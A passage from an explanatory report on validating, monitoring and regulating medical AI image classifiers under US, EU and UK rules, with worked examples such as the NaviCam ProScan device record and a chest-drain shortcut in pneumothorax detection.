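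Accuracy is even harder to check in rare groups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking whether the software is as accurate as human readers in one group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations of women in that group. Few hospitals could do this alone, which is the main reason for pooling results in a registry. The American College of Radiology runs one, called Assess-AI, that compares software outputs with radiologists' reports. Reports arrive much sooner than biopsies, but if a radiologist follows the software's mistakes, it will look more accurate than it is.

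When a fault is found, the manufacturer may recall the device, which means correcting it or withdrawing it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised in the United States with official recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. The other 890 devices may have faults that nobody has noticed, since a slow loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice than a software crash.

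### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

Tracking disagreements works only while clinicians can still recognise disease without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres had lost some of that ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

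The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

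The study is still weak evidence that the software caused a loss of skill. Nobody randomly assigned patients or doctors to the two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the examinations they did with the software, which is also below the original 28.4%. Unless the software made them worse even while it was running, something else had probably changed as well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's marks, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

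Looking for growths on video also differs from reading an X-ray, and a hospital can't use the study to estimate how fast its radiologists might decline. The possibility of such a decline matters more for radiology than the size of this one result suggests, because many safeguards assume a competent reader. A radiologist who can no longer find a faint lung edge can't reject a false "normal" label, and the hospital can't use her reports to detect that the software has started to miss collapsed lungs.

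A hospital could measure how well a radiologist reads without the software by hiding its output on a small random sample of cases until she has recorded her opinion. If the sample includes 2,000 of the hospital's 40,000 X-rays a year and 5% of those 2,000 show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the hospital gets 100 unassisted readings of the condition each year. A fall in her sensitivity from 90% to 75% would probably show up within a year, though a fall to 85% probably would not. She could see the output before finalizing the report, so the patient would still benefit from both readings.

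## What regulators require and what they could require

A regulator has usually allowed the manufacturer to sell a classifier before a hospital can test or monitor it. To qualify for one exemption from regulation under American law, medical software must let a clinician "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the condition does not require manufacturers to reveal what a network used to reach a diagnosis.

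### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, for software that helps clinicians make decisions. Software that meets four criteria is not legally a medical device, so its maker can sell it without going through the FDA. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria:

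1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct that decision.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

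An image classifier fails the first criterion no matter how well its output is explained, so even a concept bottleneck model that listed every sign and every weight would still be a device. The FDA defines medical images broadly, to include X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides, skin photographs, and pictures taken for a non-medical purpose if software analyses them for a medical one.

The FDA may treat two products that produce the same text differently if only one of them analyses the image. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of FDA webinar slides, gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis. If only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. If the software also analyses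 the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under FDA oversight. Programs that draft reports directly from chest X-rays are in this regulated group.

However, the FDA counts a summary of what a legally marketed detection product found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present", as medical information. Another program could combine that summary with the patient's age and blood tests to suggest follow-up, and might qualify for the exemption. The clinician could review every step of the new program's reasoning, but she still could not see what the detection network based its finding on.

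### What the FDA means by "basis"

The FDA's explanation of the fourth criterion is still useful for understanding image software because it describes what a clinician needs to review a recommendation. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling cover four subjects. The right-hand column applies them to the invented drain detector from the audits. The detector is image software, so it couldn't use the exemption, but it is a good test of the definition.

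| The FDA's recommendation | What the maker of the drain detector could write |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Helps hospital doctors detect pneumothorax in adults |
| Required inputs and their quality | One frontal chest X-ray |
| Method, data and validation results | Convolutional network; sensitivity 80% and specificity 99% in 1,000 patients |
| Relevant facts and unknowns about this patient | No earlier X-ray available for comparison |

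Every entry would be true, but the doctor still wouldn't learn that the software responds to drains. In this sense the "basis" is mostly performance evidence, plus an account of how the developers obtained it.

Such an account could also reveal the failure through validation results. The FDA recommends enough detail about validation for a clinician to judge the software's limits in particular groups of patients. If the maker had tested the detector separately on patients without drains, it would have to report that the detector found none of the 40 to follow this recommendation. The doctor would then know when to ignore the software, though not why it fails.

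In its guidance, the FDA writes that a clear view of how the software applied its logic to the individual patient will help the clinician. Its examples are matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline and comparing a result with a database of normal values. A doctor can repeat either step herself, but she can't repeat a sum over CheXNet's 1,024 unnamed features. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't explain how a neural network could provide an equivalent.

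*FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets an earlier version, dated 6 January, in much the same way. By its reading, the FDA's test is still whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation, whether or not the software uses machine learning. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the change could not have exempted image classifiers from regulation, because Congress wrote the first criterion into the statute.

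The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians have too little time to review the basis of a recommendation and automation bias gets worse under pressure. This is sensible, but experiments on clinicians suggest that time isn't the only obstacle. In the study by Jabbour's team, heatmaps marked the area that a biased model was using, and clinicians still followed its advice. Clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation therefore can't be relied on to catch a bad one.

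### Routes to the American market

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) explains how a new kind of software gets to market. Any type of device that nobody sold before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, the strictest class, whatever its risk. A class III device needs premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Manufacturers of image software usually avoid this review in one of two ways.

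If no similar device is on the market, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II. For class II, the FDA writes special controls, which are requirements that every later device of the same type must also meet. If a similar device exists, the manufacturer can submit a 510(k) notification, which must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, known as the predicate.

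A De Novo grant can open the 510(k) route to later devices of the same type. In December 2023 the FDA granted a De Novo request for NaviCam ProScan, which analyses video from a swallowed camera. In March 2026 it sent the Portuguese company DigestAID a 510(k) letter for Deep Capsule, a later product of the same type (FDA, 2026). The FDA can also move a whole type of device to a lower class. Alexander (2026), in *FDA reclassifies skin lesion diagnostic devices*, reports that in March the agency moved optical devices that detect melanoma from class III to class II with special controls.

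A 510(k) is quicker than a De Novo request because the FDA has already decided which risks matter. For the same reason, if the agency overlooked a risk in the original device, later devices can have the same risk, so the content of the special controls is very important.

### The public record of one device

NaviCam ProScan is for adults with suspected bleeding in the small bowel. It uses convolutional networks to recognise which part of the digestive tract an image shows and to draw boxes around possible lesions in the small bowel. The FDA (2024) reissued the classification order a year after the original, to clarify what the company must study once the product is on sale. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA has since written the classification into its regulations.

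The special controls in the FDA order include these:

- The clinical test must use patients who represent the intended ones, from sites that played no part in training the model.
- The manufacturer must report results for each site, relevant demographic group and imaging system.
- It must also test the algorithm alone, without a clinician.
- The labelling must summarise the tests and warn users against relying too much on the device.
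- The manufacturer must collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that this is unnecessary.

These controls cover external validation, subgroups and monitoring, which is more than many published studies cover, but they do not require the manufacturer to find out which image features the network uses.

The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, a public summary of the decision, reports that the company gathered videos from 2,642 patients at eight Chinese institutions, trained the lesion detector on 1,476 of them and tested it on another 218.

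| Test of the algorithm alone | By image | By patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.1% | 98% (127 of 129) |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 37% (33 of 89) |

The two specificities differ so much because the software counts a patient as positive if it flags even one image. It wrongly flags about 2.5% of normal images. If its errors were independent, a healthy patient with 40 images would have a 36% chance of getting no false flag (0.975⁴⁰), and a real video has far more than 40 images. The software raised a false alarm for 56 of the 89 patients without lesions, but a buyer who saw only the image-level figures would expect few false alarms.

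These 218 patients came from the same collection as the training patients, so the test was internal. For external evidence, the FDA relied on a European study in which 22 experienced clinicians read the videos of 133 patients. A clinician read each video in the usual way, and another at a different centre then read it with ProScan. A board of experts decided which patients really had lesions likely to bleed.

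| | Usual reading | Reading with ProScan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with lesions found, out of 105 | 83 | 98 |
| False positives, out of 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reading time | 33 min 42 s | 3 min 50 s |

This is good evidence that experienced readers find at least as many lesions with the software, and find them much faster. The reference standard is less reliable. According to the FDA, readers with ProScan caught every lesion that the usual reading had missed. The usual reading must therefore have caught the seven patients that readers with ProScan missed, so the reference standard included no patient with a lesion that both readings missed. Either there were no such patients, or the expert board missed them too. The board consisted of five of the study's own 22 readers, so it may have made similar mistakes to the other readers, and both ways of reading may be less sensitive than they appear.

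The reading times also conflict with the labelling. The FDA's main safeguard against missed lesions is the instruction that clinicians should always review the entire video carefully. A reader who finishes in under four minutes has probably looked mainly at the images the software selected. Clinicians can keep the safeguard only by giving up most of the time the software saves.

The software that recognises the part of the digestive tract has a less obvious weakness. The lesion detector examines only images labelled as small bowel, so it never checks a small-bowel image that has been labelled as something else. The summary gives a sensitivity of 99.3% for recognising the small bowel, but that figure uses the threshold that worked best on the test images. The published counts show that when the software picks the most probable location, as the finished device appears to do, it recognises 2,986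 of 3,366 small-bowel images, or 89%, and labels most of the others as stomach. Many of these errors may fall near the exit of the stomach, where a few mislabelled images matter little, and the FDA regards the risk as minimal. An outsider can notice the discrepancy only because the FDA published the counts.

The FDA acknowledges that uncertainties remain. The European study did not measure the algorithm's accuracy separately from the clinicians', and less experienced readers might rely on the algorithm more. All the patients used for training and internal testing were Asian, and the European study did not record race or ethnicity. The public summary describes no study at an American hospital.

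A compulsory follow-up study is supposed to answer some of these questions. The FDA gave the company 30 days to submit a plan and two years from the plan's approval to enrol all the patients. If the agency approved the plan in the 60 days it expected to take, enrolment would end around February 2027, more than three years after the device's authorisation. The study will measure how often the software is right, with and without a clinician, but it will not establish whether the network responds to the lesion itself or to something that often accompanies it, such as nearby blood or bubbles.

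### Software that changes after authorisation

Retraining a network produces a different classifier, and Vara retrained its network three times during the German screening study. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time.

The FDA order published in June 2026 covers software of this kind. It arose from a Caption Health product that measures how well the heart pumps and doesn't classify disease, but the same approach could apply to a classifier. The manufacturer must describe the planned changes, specify how it will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. The labelling must state that a plan exists and include a version history, the current performance and an explanation of how users will learn about changes.

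How much protection this gives depends on the test each new version must pass. Suppose a plan for a pneumothorax network requires at least 90% sensitivity on a fixed set of 200 patients, 160 of whom have chest drains.

| Patients found | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain, out of 160 | 146 | 160 |
| Without a drain, out of 40 | 36 | 20 |
| All, out of 200 | 182 (91%) | 180 (90%) |

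The new version passes, although its sensitivity for untreated patients has dropped from 90% to 50%. Retraining has made it rely more on the shortcut, but the overall figure does not show this.

The Caption Health order contains a provision that could prevent such a result. It requires the test data to include enough cases from important groups, including those defined by "clinically relevant confounders", to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval. A confounder here is something that accompanies the condition and can distort the result, as a chest drain would. The capsule endoscopy order requires results by site, demographic group and imaging system but doesn't mention confounders. The FDA's rules for radiology software that triages scans or detects disease use the same wording as the Caption Health order. The agency therefore already has wording that covers testing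 for known shortcuts, but it doesn't apply this to every type of image software, and someone must first recognise the confounder.

### American guidance in preparation

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. The draft covers the description of training and test data, performance in subgroups, monitoring after sale, and a "model card", a short standard summary of a model for its users. It remained a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aimed to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI.

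Generative software, which writes text or creates images, is harder to test than a classifier with fourteen scores because nobody can list all its possible outputs. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the subject and invited comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper is not even draft guidance and creates no new obligations.

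*FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes the main ideas. The FDA would judge risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A manufacturer would then show the software's competence somewhat as a doctor does, first testing its knowledge, safety and communication against benchmarks, then confirming its competence in realistic clinical conditions.

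The comparison with doctors has a weakness for images, because an examiner can usually assume that a candidate who names the right disease has looked at the X-ray. GPT-4V often chose the right answer while describing the image wrongly, so scoring only the diagnosis would have credited it with skills it lacked. A competency test for report-writing software would therefore need to include cases in which the image has been swapped for another.

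The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would be riskiest for faults that affect only a few patients, such as those with a collapsed lung but no chest drain, because monitoring is slow to reveal such faults.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm a wrong output could cause. Software that informs a diagnosis is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence and keep collecting it after sale, but the Regulation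 doesn't require an explanation of individual outputs.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device must be assessed by a notified body. Three of its articles are relevant to the basis of a diagnosis.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose product has none could argue that it has nothing to describe.

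Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably the least effective of these. When Chanda and colleagues told clinicians which predictions were uncertain, the clinicians' trust hardly changed, and a general warning in a manual is likely to do less.

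Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. It covers systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for credit or employment, but most medical devices are high-risk under a different provision. A patient has no general right under Article 86 to learn why a classifier classified her mammogram as suspicious. Systems that triage emergency patients are on the list, so the article could cover some diagnostic software if a hospital uses it for triage.

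Articles 13 and 14 did not yet apply to medical devices in autumn 2026, and that year's Omnibus amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk duties further. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed revising device law to move medical devices to a part of the Act for products governed mainly by their own sector's rules. Requirements like those in Articles 13 and 14 would then apply to image classifiers only through device law. Manufacturers had complained that they would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The complaint is reasonable with regard to paperwork, but device law alone has no equivalent of Article 13's provision on explaining outputs.

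European data protection law may entitle patients to more explanation than the AI Act does. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a woman who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough. A company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the idea behind a counterfactual image. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

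The ruling concerned credit and may not apply to medical images. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it would most plausibly apply to autonomous eye screening. It would be harder to invoke when a radiologist reads the X-ray and makes her own diagnosis. Even where the right applies, a company could satisfy a patient with a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the network used, unless someone tests the explanation against the network.

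Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which derive from older European law. These rules place much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move riskier software into higher classes. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. For now, British law gives hospitals less assurance before purchase than American or EU law, so local acceptance tests matter more in Britain.

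### What public summaries disclose

Most devices have much less informative public summaries than NaviCam. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries described only retrospective studies for 126 devices and mentioned performance in demographic subgroups for only 17. For 93 devices, no test at more than one site was publicly reported. Wu and colleagues also trained pneumothorax classifiers on X-rays from one hospital at a time and found that they performed worse at other hospitals, so the missing information matters for this kind of product.

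*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) also examined the summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients tested, and fewer than one in five gave their ages.

These studies cover only public information. The FDA may have received much more in confidence, so a missing subgroup result doesn't prove that nobody did the test. But a hospital has to choose between products using the public record. If only the agency has the figures, the hospital can't calculate predictive values for its own patients or look for subgroups in which a product performs poorly.

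A summary can also include subgroup results that are too vague to be useful. The FDA reports that ProScan's results showed no major differences by sex, age or lesion type, but gives no figures. The algorithm missed only two patients with lesions in that test. With so few misses, sensitivity would appear equal across almost any split of the patients, even if the software were much worse for one group.

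Even less information is public in Europe, where the Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. For most image classifiers, a European hospital therefore depends on published studies and what the manufacturer chooses to provide.

### Proposals for further requirements

The broadest proposals are in *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on. It contains 30 recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Under these, developers should look for likely sources of bias early, test on outside data and in realistic conditions, and keep monitoring the system in use. They should also first establish with users whether an explanation is needed and what kind, then evaluate whether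 it is correct and how it affects users. Few of the heatmaps in published studies would meet that standard, because many have not been checked at all or have only an expert's opinion that they look right.

FUTURE-AI is voluntary, and turning it into law would be difficult because many of its recommendations depend on judgement. A regulator can easily check whether a company tested its product at three outside hospitals, but it is much harder to check whether the company has considered bias carefully enough.

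Some clinicians and researchers oppose any general requirement for explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't justify trust in an individual diagnosis, so a rule requiring them could produce convincing pictures without improving safety. A manufacturer could comply with such a rule by adding Grad-CAM to its display. London objects that the rule might also favour a less accurate product that is easier to explain. Both objections are strong against a duty to display an explanation to clinicians, but much weaker against a duty to investigate the network before sale, when developers can test any hypothesis they draw from a heatmap.

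Regulators could also require manufacturers to audit their software for shortcuts. When the cue is known, the audit needn't be expensive. A manufacturer of pneumothorax software could collect X-rays of 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax and report how many the software detects. Forty cases are too few to detect a modest weakness, but enough to reveal that the software relies on the chest drains used in treatment. Erasing the drains from some other X-rays would then show whether the drain itself changes the score.

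Cost becomes a serious objection when regulators ask for precise results in many groups. Testing on the 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms that Kelly and colleagues estimate for each group of women would strain a small company, especially if every retrained version needed a new test. A regulator could reduce the burden by holding a shared set of test images that no manufacturer can see. Each company would submit its software and receive only the results. The regulator would have to replace the images from time to time, because companies that submit many versions could gradually tune their products to the test.

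Manufacturers also object to disclosing their models and data. McKinney's team gave commercial, safety and privacy reasons for keeping its trained model private. These reasons don't apply to a table of results for patients with and without drains, because readers couldn't use it to work out the network's weights or identify a patient. Hospitals most need this table when the results are poor, even though publishing it might then cost the company sales.
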